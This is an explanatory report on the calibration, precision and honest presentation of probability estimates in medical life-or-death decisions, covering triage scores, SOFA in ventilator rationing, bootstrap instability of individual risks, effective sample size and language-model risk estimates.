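# Precision, calibration and honesty of probability estimates in AI life-or-death decision support

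## Triage, risk scores and what makes a probability calibrated

In medicine, a risk estimate is a model's probability that a patient will have some outcome, such as death in hospital, within a set time. Hospitals use these estimates when deciding whom to treat first, whom to admit to intensive care and how to share out scarce treatments. They also come up when doctors and families discuss whether to continue life support. For decades the estimates came mostly from scores that a nurse or doctor could add up at the bedside. Models trained on hospital records now produce many of them, and researchers have begun to ask general-purpose language models for them.

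### The decisions and the tools

The most frequent of these decisions is triage in the emergency department, where staff sort arriving patients by urgency. (The word also covers decisions about the level of care a patient gets and about who receives a scarce resource.) More than 70% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scheme that combines vital signs with a nurse's judgement. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) compared the assigned level with the care patients later needed in 5.3 million visits to 21 hospitals in northern California. They judged 32.2% of the visits mistriaged. Most of those patients received too urgent a level, but in 3.3% of all visits the level was not urgent enough, and the index identified only 66% of critically ill patients. The comparison is harsh because it uses hindsight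 that no triage nurse has, and a newer version of the index came out in 2023. Still, triage could be improved, and Sax and colleagues called for a more data-driven approach.

Admission to intensive care poses the same problem, but with fewer beds. When ventilators or donor organs run short, a scheme that favours patients more likely to survive has to estimate each candidate's chance of survival, and a wrong estimate moves one patient ahead of another. For patients on life support, the estimate affects whether treatment stops.

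The oldest tools are points-based. The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which dates from 1996, grades six organ systems and adds the grades into a total from 0 to 24, as *Does SOFA-2 improve mortality prediction in sepsis?* describes. To turn a total of 11 into a probability of death, somebody has to look up what share of earlier patients with 11 points died, perhaps in other hospitals or another decade. The score's designers meant it to track failing organs and not mainly to predict death, as *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis* notes.

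Machine-learning models output a probability directly, without the look-up. Developers fit them to the records of past patients with known outcomes. A language model needs no such fitting and writes out a figure when asked, which researchers call verbalised confidence. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) found that leading language models gave realistic estimates of cancer survival this way, though they ranked patients less well than a model built for the task. Decision models generate no text and assign a probability to each of a set of predefined answers.

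### Ranking patients and getting the number right

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For mortality, every patient who died is paired with every patient who survived, and the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* reports an AUROC for mortality of 0.79 for SOFA's 2025 revision and 0.77 for the original. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, pooled four studies of AI-assisted triage in adults and found an AUROC of 0.874.

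Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 20% risk, about 20% have the outcome. The AUROC does not measure this, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. If someone halves every risk of death that a well-calibrated model produces, a patient at 60% moves to 30% and a patient at 30% moves to 15%. All patients keep their order, so the AUROC stays the same, but twice as many die as predicted. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example, in which the output of an ovarian cancer model is divided by 100. Even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery, although the AUROC would be unchanged.

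In *MedJev*, Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested an open decision model on hospital records. It predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.902 for a conventional model trained on the same hospital's data. But its average risk estimate was 31.2%, and only 2.6% of the patients died. A two-parameter correction removed almost all of this error without changing how patients ranked by risk. The correction needs only 50 to 200 local patients with known outcomes.

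Readers of the medical literature often cannot tell whether a model has this fault. Ashour and El-Banna found calibration poorly reported in the triage studies they reviewed, and *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in cardiac surgery, describes calibration as the performance measure that machine-learning studies most often leave out. The published version of the guidance from Van Calster's group, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), includes a calibration plot among the few things that every evaluation should report.

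### A worked example

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 20% risk of death, and 120 of them die. The expected number of deaths is 200, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 120/200 = 0.6. A ratio of 1 would mean that expected and observed deaths match, and a ratio below 1 means that the model overestimates risk.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each patient's stated probability of death and the outcome, with death counted as 1 and survival as 0. Lower scores are better. Each of the 120 deaths contributes (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and each of the 880 survivors contributes 0.2² = 0.04. The total is 76.8 + 35.2 = 112, which gives a score of 0.112 when divided by the 1,000 patients. If the model had given everyone 12%, the score would have been 0.1056.

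The difference between those scores is 0.0064, the square of the 0.08 gap between the stated 20% and the observed 12%. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) gives the general formula. If we group patients by stated probability, the Brier score is the average squared gap between stated and observed risk across the groups, plus a remainder that depends only on how mixed the outcomes are within each group. This example has one group, with a squared gap of 0.0064 and a remainder of 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1056.

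That remainder is why calibration alone is not enough either. A model that gives all 1,000 patients a 12% risk of death is perfectly calibrated on them but useless for triage, with an AUROC of 0.5. To get a Brier score below 0.1056, a model has to sort patients into groups whose actual death rates differ, a quality that *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) calls resolution.

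*Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026), a study of a model that predicts death in intensive care, shows that both parts of the formula matter. On patients from an outside database, the model's raw risks had a Brier score of 0.174, worse than the 0.105 that a constant prediction at the observed death rate would have scored. The developers had trained the model as if deaths and survivals were equally common, which inflated its risks. After recalibration, the model scored 0.088, because it already ranked patients well.

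### Plots and summary measures

When stated risks vary from patient to patient, a single ratio can mislead because errors at high and low risks may cancel out. A calibration plot avoids this by showing stated risk on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis, either for groups of patients (often ten of equal size) or as a smoothed curve. A well-calibrated model follows the diagonal, and a curve below it means the model overestimates risk. The worked example gives only one point, at a stated risk of 20% and an observed frequency of 12%. A precise curve requires a lot of data. *Calibration* (2019), an opinion article from STRATOS, an international initiative on statistical methods, cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without, so the example, with 120 deaths, would fall short.

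Two numbers summarise the curve, and both come from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log-odds of the stated risks. The calibration intercept measures whether the risks are too high or too low overall. It should be 0, and a negative value means overestimation. In the example it is about −0.61, the log-odds of 12% minus the log-odds of 20%. The calibration slope measures the spread of the risks. It should be 1, and a lower value means the risks are too extreme, that is, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk patients. Overfitting, in which a model learns the noise in its training data, typically produces this pattern. The intensive-care model just described had a slope of 0.72 in the outside database even after recalibration, so its highest and lowest risks were still too extreme although its average risk was nearly right.

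Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated and observed risk over groups of predictions, weighted by group size. In the example it is 0.08. For hospital death, Lee and colleagues report an ECE of 0.286, which is exactly the difference between 31.2% and 2.6%. The two figures can match only if the model did not underestimate risk in any group. ECE is popular in machine learning because it is a single number, but *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) notes that it is a biased estimate of the true error and depends strongly on how many groups the analyst chooses. ECE also doesn't show whether the risks are too high or too low. Risks that are 8 points too low give the same ECE as risks that are 8 points too high, although these are very different mistakes for a patient waiting in an emergency department.

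### From a probability to a decision

A decision threshold is the risk above which staff take an action, such as answering an alert or admitting a patient to intensive care. Its proper place follows from the harms of the two possible errors. Let B be the benefit of acting on a patient who will have the outcome, which is also what a missed case loses, and let H be the harm of acting on a patient who will not. For a patient whose true risk is p, acting brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. The two balance at the threshold t, where

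t / (1 − t) = H / B.

At a threshold of 10%, H/B is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. A hospital that sets its alert at 10% is thus implicitly treating a missed case as nine times as bad as a needless alert. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) expresses the same trade-off as accepting nine false positives for each true positive. At a 5% threshold, the number is nineteen. Van Calster and colleagues insist that choosing a threshold is a medical judgement that no statistical optimum can replace, and doctors differ over it. For advanced surgery on a suspected ovarian cancer, clinicians from several countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%.

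All of this assumes that p is right. If the threshold for the same 1,000 patients is 15%, a stated risk of 20% triggers an alert for every one of them, although at the observed rate of 12% none should. The usual measure of the damage is net benefit, which is true positives per patient, minus false positives per patient multiplied by t/(1 − t). Here it is 0.12 − 0.88 × 0.15/0.85, or about −0.035, which is worse than the zero from switching the model off. At a threshold of 10%, the same overestimate does no harm, because 12% and 20% are both above the threshold.

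Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, proves that acting on a model's alerts is better than treating nobody exactly when the observed rate among flagged patients exceeds the threshold. Underestimation does harm by leaving patients below the threshold who belong above it. If the observed rate among unflagged patients reaches the threshold, treating everyone would be at least as good as following the alerts.

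Poor calibration can affect the treatment of many people. *Calibration* cites a comparison of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk in 2 million British patients. Their AUROCs were almost identical, but choosing on AUROC alone would have favoured NICE Framingham, at 0.776, over QRISK2, at 0.771. NICE Framingham overestimated risk, which would lead to overtreatment. At the customary 20% threshold, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2.

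### Calibration, precision and honesty

Suppose engineers correct the model in the example so that it outputs 12% for everyone. It is then calibrated for these patients, because calibration only requires the number to be right on average. But the thousand patients might consist of 500 with a 2% risk of death and 500 with a 22% risk, which also makes 120 deaths. The estimate would then be wrong for every patient, even though it is calibrated for the group. Statisticians use the term strong calibration when predicted and actual risk match for every combination of patient characteristics, which *Calibration* treats as a utopian goal.

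Precision is how finely a number is stated. Even for the group, 120 deaths in 1,000 are compatible with an underlying rate of roughly 10% to 14%. Showing 12.3% on a screen would be false precision, which means stating a number more finely, or with less doubt, than the evidence allows. The uncertainty is usually greater for a single patient.

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, used four differently worded prompts to have GPT-5.3 Instant estimate the risk of death, to two decimal places, for each of 435 intensive-care patients with bleeding in the brain. The AUROC stayed between 0.861 and 0.874 across the prompts, but the number of patients whom the model put at 50% or higher ranged from about 190 to about 300, judging by the reported sensitivities and specificities. Some of that spread may come from the sample cases in two of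 the prompts, all of them patients who had died, but the two prompts without sample cases still differed by nearly 40 patients. If rewording a prompt can change the estimates this much, the second decimal place means very little as a measure of risk. Calibration also looks doubtful, since under the plainest prompt the model put some 237 patients at 50% or higher, and 83 of them (35%) died. Kuo and colleagues ran no formal calibration analysis and treated the outputs as relative scores.

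A reported probability is honest if the report makes clear the limits of the information behind it. This definition does not depend on whether the model has intentions. A figure of 12% may be based on thousands of similar patients in the training data, or it may be little more than the hospital average because the patient's record contained nothing informative. Both figures can be calibrated and rounded to the same digit. A doctor would want to treat them differently, but can do so only if the display distinguishes them.

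In *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, an older language model, first-day notes on intensive-care patients with kidney failure and asked for one word, yes or no, on whether the patient was at risk of dying in hospital. It answered yes for 93% of those who died but no for only 13% of those who survived, and the probabilities behind its answers were overconfident, particularly when it was wrong. Because a one-word answer shows none of this, the researchers added conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of answers, sometimes both yes and no, built to contain the true one at a chosen rate. They chose 90%, and the sets contained the true answer for 90.4% of patients. However, the rate was 99.7% among patients who died and 81.1% among survivors, so the method met its 90% target only on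 average.

A probability can meet all these criteria and still do harm once people act on it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues show that a model can stay calibrated after a hospital adopts it but worsen outcomes, through what they call self-fulfilling prophecies. If a high stated risk leads doctors to withdraw treatment, the death that follows appears in the records as a correct prediction. Good calibration in past data is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a model is safe to use in decisions about stopping life support.

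## What theory and simulation show about one patient's risk

Calibration is a property of groups, but emergency and intensive care decisions concern one patient at a time. Statisticians have asked what a risk estimate can mean for a single patient, and how easily it could have been different. Much of their evidence comes from simulations in which they build hundreds or thousands of models that a hospital might equally well have used, and compare the risks these models give the same person.

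### The reference class problem

In the worked example, 120 of the thousand patients died. Suppose again that half of the thousand have a 2% risk and half a 22% risk. If a blood test can tell the halves apart, a patient who tests positive moves from a group in which 12% die to one in which 22% die, although nothing about the patient has changed. A further test might split the 22% group again. Every patient belongs to many such groups, and each figure is a correct frequency for one of them.

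Steyerberg (2026), in a keynote lecture, described the reference class problem as the dilemma of which group to use when assigning a probability to a unique event. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, conclude that truly individual risks do not exist. A model's risk estimate is the frequency of the outcome among patients with the same values of the predictors its developers chose. Two well-calibrated models can therefore give the same patient different risks.

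The narrowest group is not always best, because each added characteristic leaves fewer earlier patients who match. With enough characteristics, every patient is unique and there are no earlier outcomes to count. Assuming a pattern, for instance that each extra year of age multiplies the odds of death by the same factor, allows a model to use data from patients who differ. The estimate then depends on the assumption as well as on the data.

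### Chance and ignorance

Even with the best possible model, two patients with identical records can have different outcomes. Statisticians call this chance in the outcome itself aleatoric uncertainty. A stated risk of 20% already expresses it, so a patient's death does not prove that estimate wrong. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about what the best model would be. Barreñada and colleagues divide it into estimation, model and applicability uncertainty.

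Estimation uncertainty comes from the limited number of patients in the training data. If the developers had sampled different patients from the same population, the same method would have produced somewhat different coefficients. Model uncertainty comes from choices such as whether to use regression or decision trees and which predictors to include. Applicability uncertainty comes from differences between the training data and the setting where a hospital uses the model. Laboratories use different test kits, and patients differ between countries and decades. The researcher's skill and habits also affect all of this. For example, some analysts discard incomplete records or reduce a continuous measurement to "high" and "low", both of which statisticians generally discourage.

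Readers of a risk display need to know that the usual 95% interval covers only estimation uncertainty. It leaves out uncertainty about the modelling choices and about whether the hospital using the model resembles the one where it was developed.

### The same hundred patients under 59,400 models

To see how much each source contributes, Barreñada and colleagues used models that estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The models predict a diagnosis, not a death, but their estimates help decide whether a patient goes to a specialist cancer surgeon, commonly at a risk threshold of 10%. The researchers had the records of 1,122 patients who had surgery in Leuven, Belgium, between 1999 and 2015, and set 100 aside as a fixed test group.

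Their preferred model was a logistic regression with six predictors, among them age, tumour size and the blood marker CA125. They then varied it as other teams might have, using 33 ways of building the model, 6 ways of measuring the tumour and handling missing CA125 values, and training data from 3 hospitals (Leuven, Malmö and Rome). These combine into 594 scenarios. They drew 100 random training samples for each scenario, which gave 59,400 models for each training sample size (400, 2,000 and 10,000 patients). The larger sizes required synthetic patients, which software generated to mimic the real records.

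Each test patient thus received 59,400 risk estimates at each training size. The 95% range in the table below is the distance between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of a patient's estimates. Disagreement is the share of models whose estimate falls on the opposite side of the 10% threshold from the majority, so it cannot exceed 50%. Both are averages over the 100 patients. The "sampling only" columns come from 100 models of the preferred design that differ only in their training sample.

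| Training patients | 95% range, sampling only | 95% range, all sources | Disagreement, sampling only | Disagreement, all sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 6% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 2% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 1% | 11% |

With 10,000 training patients, a patient's estimates spanned 4 percentage points on average from sampling alone and 39 from all sources of variation together. For the worst-affected patient, they spanned nearly the whole scale from 0 to 1. More data almost removed the disagreement due to sampling, but the disagreement from all sources together fell only from 12% to 11%. The mean AUROC stayed between 0.92 and 0.93 throughout, and the average calibration error barely changed, so the usual population-level measures did not reveal the problem.

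No single choice explains the spread. With 10,000 training patients, switching among the 33 modelling approaches produced an average range of 0.18 in a patient's estimated risk. For logistic regression, changing the hospital produced a range of 0.11, and changing the measurements and the handling of missing data produced 0.09. The share of patients with malignant tumours varied widely between hospitals, from 23% in Malmö to 37% in Leuven and about half in Rome.

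A careful team would reject some of the scenarios behind the figure of 0.39, such as those that fill in missing CA125 values using the patient's diagnosis, which nobody knows before surgery. Individual models also varied much more than the averages suggest, with AUROCs from 0.83 to 0.98 at the largest training size, and some would have done worse at the 10% threshold than a policy of treating everyone alike. However, every model used the same six predictors, so the exercise left out the choice of predictors, which is what the reference class problem is about. Barreñada and colleagues think they probably underestimated the full uncertainty. Ranges also tend to be narrower for rarer outcomes, such as death in hospital. The contrast between 0.04 and 0.39 is probably a better guide to other settings than either number alone.

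*The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* (2019), an earlier study, found the same pattern in models of cardiovascular risk in England. The models differed in their predictors, how they handled missing data, and whether they allowed for region and for falling disease rates. Individuals' estimated risks changed considerably between models, but conventional performance measures did not detect this. The researchers extrapolated that 3.8 million people could be wrongly classed as needing statins depending on the model, mainly on whether it allowed for the trend in disease rates over time.

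### Bootstrapping a model

A developer normally has one data set and cannot collect a hundred others. The bootstrap imitates doing so by resampling the data already in hand. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, set out the procedure:

1. Develop the model on the full data set of n patients and record each patient's estimated risk.
2. Draw n patients at random from that data set, putting each one back after the draw, so that some patients appear several times and others not at all.
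3. Develop a new model on this sample, repeating every step of the original method, including any selection of predictors.
4. Use the new model to estimate the risk of every patient in the original data set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are at least 200 new models.
6. For each patient, compare the new estimates with the original one. The central 95% of them form an uncertainty interval.

They applied this to GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving drugs with 40,830 heart-attack patients, of whom 2,851 (7%) died within 30 days. They built one model on all of the patients and another, with the same method and eight predictors, on a random 500, of whom 35 died. When the large model estimated a patient's risk at 20%, its bootstrap versions gave estimates between 15% and 25%. When the small model estimated 20%, its bootstrap versions ranged from about 0 to 80%. Yet the small model had the higher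 AUROC in its own data, 0.82 against 0.80, and 95% of its bootstrap versions scored between 0.77 and 0.82. The AUROC averages over all pairs of patients, so large errors for individuals can leave it almost unchanged.

Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, repeated the comparison with 10,000 bootstrap models and tracked the same five people's estimated risks across both data sets. The model built on the smaller data set estimated one person's risk at 24%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 58%. A doctor who saw only the 24% could not tell that a model built on another 500 patients from the same trial could easily have estimated 10% or 50%.

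In a simulation, the researcher sets each patient's true risk, so estimates can be checked against it. The bootstrap shows only how far estimates scatter, because it uses real patients, whose true risk is unknown. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, generated 1,000 training sets of 100 patients each and applied the resulting models to a person whose true risk was about 50%. The estimates ranged from 14% to 85%. With 5,000 training patients, they were still off by up to about 10 percentage points. The recommended minimum for this problem, 385 patients, was enough to stabilize the average risk and the calibration curve, but estimates for individuals remained very unstable.

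Neural networks add a source of variation that ordinary regression lacks, because their training starts from random numbers. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, trained models 100 times on simulated patients. When each run used a new sample of 500 patients, the 95% range of predicted risk for people with a true risk between 40% and 50% was 26 percentage points for logistic regression and 49 for a two-layer network, though the models were about equally accurate overall. When the training data stayed the same and only the random starting point changed, the network's range was still about 14 points. Miller and Blume call this comparable to the effect of new data, but at this sample size it was less than a third as large. In the GUSTO-I data, the networks varied most for high-risk patients, but this changed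 few decisions because those patients were far above the 7% threshold.

The same uncertainty affects measures of calibration. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026) developed a heart-attack model on 1,231 GUSTO-I patients from one region and tested it on 1,717 from another. The observed-to-expected ratio was 0.76 (conventional 95% interval 0.63–0.92), so the model appeared to overestimate risk. When they also allowed for the model that another development sample might have produced, the interval widened to 0.56–1.02, which includes the ratio of 1 that indicates perfect agreement. The conventional interval is right for judging whether this particular model overestimates risk in the new region, but the wider one is more useful to a hospital that expects the developer to refit the model every year or two.

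### A biopsy decision at the threshold

Accounting for uncertainty can also change the single best estimate of a patient's risk. In the 2025 article, Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 0.05. The model's equation gives a risk of 0.051, so he would choose the biopsy, but he would decline it if he relied on the mean of his bootstrap distribution, which is 0.047. The estimates differ because the equation uses only the best-fitting coefficients, and averaging over the other plausible coefficients does not generally give the same risk.

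Riley and colleagues prefer the mean, and the threshold rule from the previous section shows why. With B and H as defined there, the expected gain from acting at a known risk p is p × B − (1 − p) × H. If p is uncertain, the expected gain is the average of this expression over the possible values of p. The expression contains no squares or other curved terms, so its average is simply

E(p) × B − (1 − E(p)) × H,

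where E(p) is the mean of the distribution. The width of the distribution has dropped out. A man at 0.047 should decline the biopsy whether his interval is narrow or wide, provided that he must decide now and on this information alone.

The change in recommendation makes little difference to him, however, because it happens where the two options are almost equally good. At a threshold of 5%, H is one nineteenth of B, so having the biopsy at a risk of 4.7% leaves him worse off, on average, by about 0.3% of the benefit of finding a cancer. He would learn more from a system that displays either estimate as "5%, close to your threshold" than from one that prints 5.1% or 4.7%.

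### Effective sample size

An interval is one way to express how much evidence lies behind an estimate. Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023), in *Effective sample size*, proposed a number of patients instead. Imagine n patients who all have the same risk p. The share of them who die will vary from one such group to another, with variance p(1 − p)/n. Now set this equal to the variance of the model's estimate for the patient in question and solve for n:

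n = p(1 − p) / variance.

The result is the number of similar patients whose average outcome would be as uncertain as the model's estimate. For logistic regression, Thomassen and colleagues derive the variance of that estimate from the patient's characteristics and the uncertainty of the coefficients. If a calculator shows a 95% interval, anyone can approximate the variance by dividing the interval's width by about 3.92 to get the standard error, then squaring it.

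CRASH, an online calculator for patients with head injuries, is one of the few that show an interval. Riley and colleagues entered a hypothetical 54-year-old and obtained a 59% risk of death or severe disability at six months, with an interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. The interval is 0.216 wide, so the standard error is 0.216/3.92 = 0.055 and the variance is about 0.0030. Dividing 0.59 × 0.41 = 0.242 by this variance gives an effective sample size of roughly 80 patients.

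For the person whose risk the small heart-attack model estimated at 24%, the interval from 8% to 58% gives a standard error of 0.128 and a variance of 0.0163. Dividing 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.182 by this variance gives roughly 11 patients. The calculation is only approximate because the interval reaches much further above the estimate than below it. Repeating it on the log-odds scale, where the interval is closer to symmetrical, also gives about 11.

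These figures suggest how many digits each estimate supports. A digit is informative only if the standard error is no larger than one unit of that digit. At a risk near 59%, the tens digit requires about 24 effective patients, the units digit about 2,400 and the first decimal place about 240,000. The CRASH estimate, with 80 effective patients, supports "about 60%", but the 9 in 59% adds little information. The estimate of 24% does not support even its first digit, so a truthful display would show a range such as "between 10% and 60%" or no number. The heart-attack model built on all 40,830 patients is much more precise, but its spread of 15% to 25% for a patient at 20% is still too wide for whole percentages.

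A patient can have a small effective sample size even when the data set is large. Thomassen and colleagues took 1,214 GUSTO-I patients, of whom 28 had arrived in shock, and fitted a logistic model with age and shock as predictors. The patients in shock had effective sample sizes between 22 and 56. Telling one of them that the estimate comes from a study of 1,214 people would be true but misleading. Leaving shock out of the model would raise the effective sample size but ignore one of the strongest predictors of death, which is the reference class problem again. Even in a model with 15 predictors built on 23,034 patients, 16 patients had effective sample sizes below 30.

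Effective sample size has two weaknesses. In logistic regression it grows without limit as the estimated risk approaches 0% or 100%, even for patients quite unlike any in the training data. Some young patients among the 1,214 had effective sample sizes above 1,214. It also assumes the model is correct, so it leaves out model and applicability uncertainty. If we stretch the definition and apply the formula to the ovarian cancer study's average ranges at 10,000 training patients, a patient with an estimated risk of 30% would have an effective sample size of about 2,000 when only sampling uncertainty is included and about 21 when all sources of uncertainty are.

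### The dispute over showing intervals

Statisticians disagree about whether users of a model should see any of this, and Sadatsafavi and colleagues described the debate as ongoing in November 2026. The case against showing it rests on decision theory. In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023) imagine a statistician who must catch a train and can take one of two buses, which arrive in time on 70% and 67% of days. The difference is well within the margin of error, but the statistician should still take the first bus because waiting for better data is not an option. The article is about whether to adopt a model, but the biopsy calculation shows that the same logic applies to one patient's risk. If a doctor has to choose between two actions now, the choice depends on the best single estimate and not on the interval around it.

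Intervals are also hard to explain. A risk of 30% already means that about 30 of 100 such patients will die, and nobody knows which. A range around the 30% adds uncertainty about the risk itself, and some researchers worry that this causes anxiety without improving decisions. Whether patients and families actually react this way has to be tested in experiments.

Riley and colleagues reply that the interval shows how strong the evidence is, and that weak evidence can be a reason not to decide at once. If 60% of a patient's distribution lies below the threshold and 40% above it, a doctor might order another test or set the model aside. They describe two men with an estimated cancer risk of 0.5% and an interval from 0.1% to 10%. A man of 85 with several other illnesses might reasonably seek no further information, while a healthy man of 40 might want more because the interval reaches 10%. Intervals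 can also show that a model serves some groups less well than others. In a model of emergency care use among chemotherapy patients, which Riley and colleagues cite, the estimates for Black patients were more uncertain than those for other groups.

The two sides partly agree. Vickers and colleagues accept that uncertainty matters for deciding whether to gather more data, and Riley and colleagues do not want intervals shown to every patient by default. In a given case, they differ mostly over whether there is a third option, such as waiting for more information. When two patients need the last intensive-care bed tonight, someone has to choose, and the interval is of little help. A decision to stop life support can often wait a day or two for another scan or a change in the patient's condition, and then it is very useful to know that a 90% risk of death could as easily have been 60%. *Uncertainty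 and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* (2022) calculates how much net benefit is lost, on average, because the true risks are uncertain. If the loss is small, more data are not worth collecting.

The acceptable width of a risk interval depends on the decision threshold. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (2025) notes that an interval from 30% to 95% may be harmless if every value in it counts as high risk. That is true when the decision is whether to start a preventive drug at 10% risk, but the same interval would be useless to a family asking whether death is nearly certain.

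Intervals can also mislead. For the ovarian cancer patients at the largest training size, an interval that reflects only sampling would have been about 4 points wide on average, while estimates from other defensible models spread over 39 points. Printing such an interval beside an estimate would itself be false precision. Riley and colleagues describe a partial remedy, which is to take the interval from a calibration curve in new patients. In their example, a breast cancer model's estimate of 80% corresponded to an actual risk between 78% and 100%, but its estimate of 20% corresponded to a risk between 25% and 45%, an interval that does not contain the estimate. This method catches errors that arise in the new population, but it gives the same interval to all patients with the same estimate, however unusual some of them are.

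### Withholding an estimate

A system could decline to give estimates that rest on almost no data, much as some systems pass uncertain cases to a human. Barreñada and colleagues suggest, as a start, requiring an effective sample size of at least 10 patients for each prediction. This rule is simple to explain to a doctor, and regression models don't need retraining to use it.

The minimum of 10 effective patients is also lenient. At a risk of 20%, 10 effective patients give a standard error of nearly 13 percentage points and an interval from roughly zero to 45%. The estimate of 24% with an interval from 8% to 58% would pass, because its effective sample size is 11. The rule would also tend to let through near-certain predictions of death, even for patients unlike any in the training data, because the effective sample size grows as a logistic model's estimate approaches 100%. These estimates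 could do the most harm in a decision about life support. A higher minimum would exclude more of the imprecise estimates, but catching near-certain predictions for unfamiliar patients needs a separate check of whether the patient resembles the people in the training data.

Barreñada and colleagues do not think unstable individual estimates make a model unusable. A decision rule can improve outcomes across a population even if another, equally good rule would have treated different people. This is a reasonable defence for screening or preventive drugs, but it is harder to accept when a family is given the estimate as one patient's risk. Barreñada and colleagues themselves urge great caution in discussing estimates with individual patients.

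### From simulated models to working hospitals

Much of this evidence comes from a single data set, the GUSTO-I trial, published in 1993. It supplied the patients for the two heart-attack models, the effective sample sizes, the calibration study and the clinical part of Miller and Blume's work. The data set is large, public and unusually complete, because almost every patient's survival status at 30 days is known. Hospital records have missing values, wrong diagnoses and treatments that change from year to year, so risk estimates could well be less stable in practice.

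The simulations also assume that the threshold alone decides a patient's care. Doctors see the patient as well as the estimate and may overrule it, so 11% disagreement between models does not mean that 11% of patients would be treated differently. The simulated outcomes also do not depend on the estimate. In a hospital, a high estimate can lead to extra care that prevents the predicted death, or to decisions that help cause it.

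Even the basic measurement of instability is missing for language models. The bootstrap requires developers to rebuild a model at least 200 times, which is infeasible when training it once is so expensive, and the formulas for effective sample size apply to regression, not to language models. Rewording the prompt, as Kuo and colleagues did, reveals some of the instability, but not what the same system would have estimated after training on other data.

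## Validation studies of hospital risk scores

An external validation tests whether a score that hospitals already use gives accurate risks. Researchers apply the finished score to patients whose data were not used to develop it, then compare the predicted risks with what happened. Simulations show how easily a patient's estimate could have been different, but they don't test whether the score is accurate.

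### How an external validation works

Researchers who validate a risk score on new patients have to keep the score fixed. If they refit its coefficients or move its cut-offs to suit those patients, they are testing a different score. They choose patients from another hospital or a later period, calculate each patient's score from the information staff had at the time of the decision, and find out who had the outcome. They then calculate the AUROC and compare predicted with observed risks, overall and in groups such as the young and the old.

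For a points-based score such as SOFA, researchers must first fit the conversion from points to risk on a separate set of patients. They must also decide how to score missing measurements. If nobody measured a patient's bilirubin, researchers usually give the liver component zero points, as if the liver were healthy. Staff in a crisis would probably do the same, but this practice makes patients with fewer tests look less ill.

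A good result in a validation study shows that the predicted risks matched the outcomes of the patients in the hospitals studied, under the care they received. It does not show what would have happened under different care. Only a trial can show whether patients do better when staff see the score.

### SOFA in ventilator rationing

When COVID-19 threatened to exhaust the supply of ventilators and intensive-care beds, US states and hospitals prepared "crisis standards of care", which are plans for rationing life support. Most ranked patients by their Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, examined three widely imitated plans. Pennsylvania's gave top priority to patients who scored below 6, New York's to those below 8 and Maryland's to those below 9. Penn LDI,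 a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, noted in 2021 that no hospital had yet had to use its plan. The evidence therefore comes from patients who received intensive care and whom researchers scored afterwards.

Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, studied 7,660 adults who needed life support at 22 hospitals in the American Midwest between March 2020 and March 2022. To imitate a surge, they sampled admissions so that 90% were COVID-19 cases. They fitted the conversion from SOFA points to risk of death at 12 hospitals in the Chicago area and tested it at 10 in the St. Louis area. In the St. Louis hospitals, SOFA had an AUROC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Grouping the scores into New York's three priority bands lowered the AUROC to 0.51.

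Calibration was also poor, even after the researchers adjusted the predicted risks to match the lower death rate in St. Louis. The average predicted risk was 13% for patients under 40 and 14% for patients over 80, but 5% of the younger group and 31% of the older group died. The younger patients had higher SOFA scores, averaging 6.25 points against 5.30. Under New York's plan, a 35-year-old with 8 points would have had lower priority than an 85-year-old with 7.

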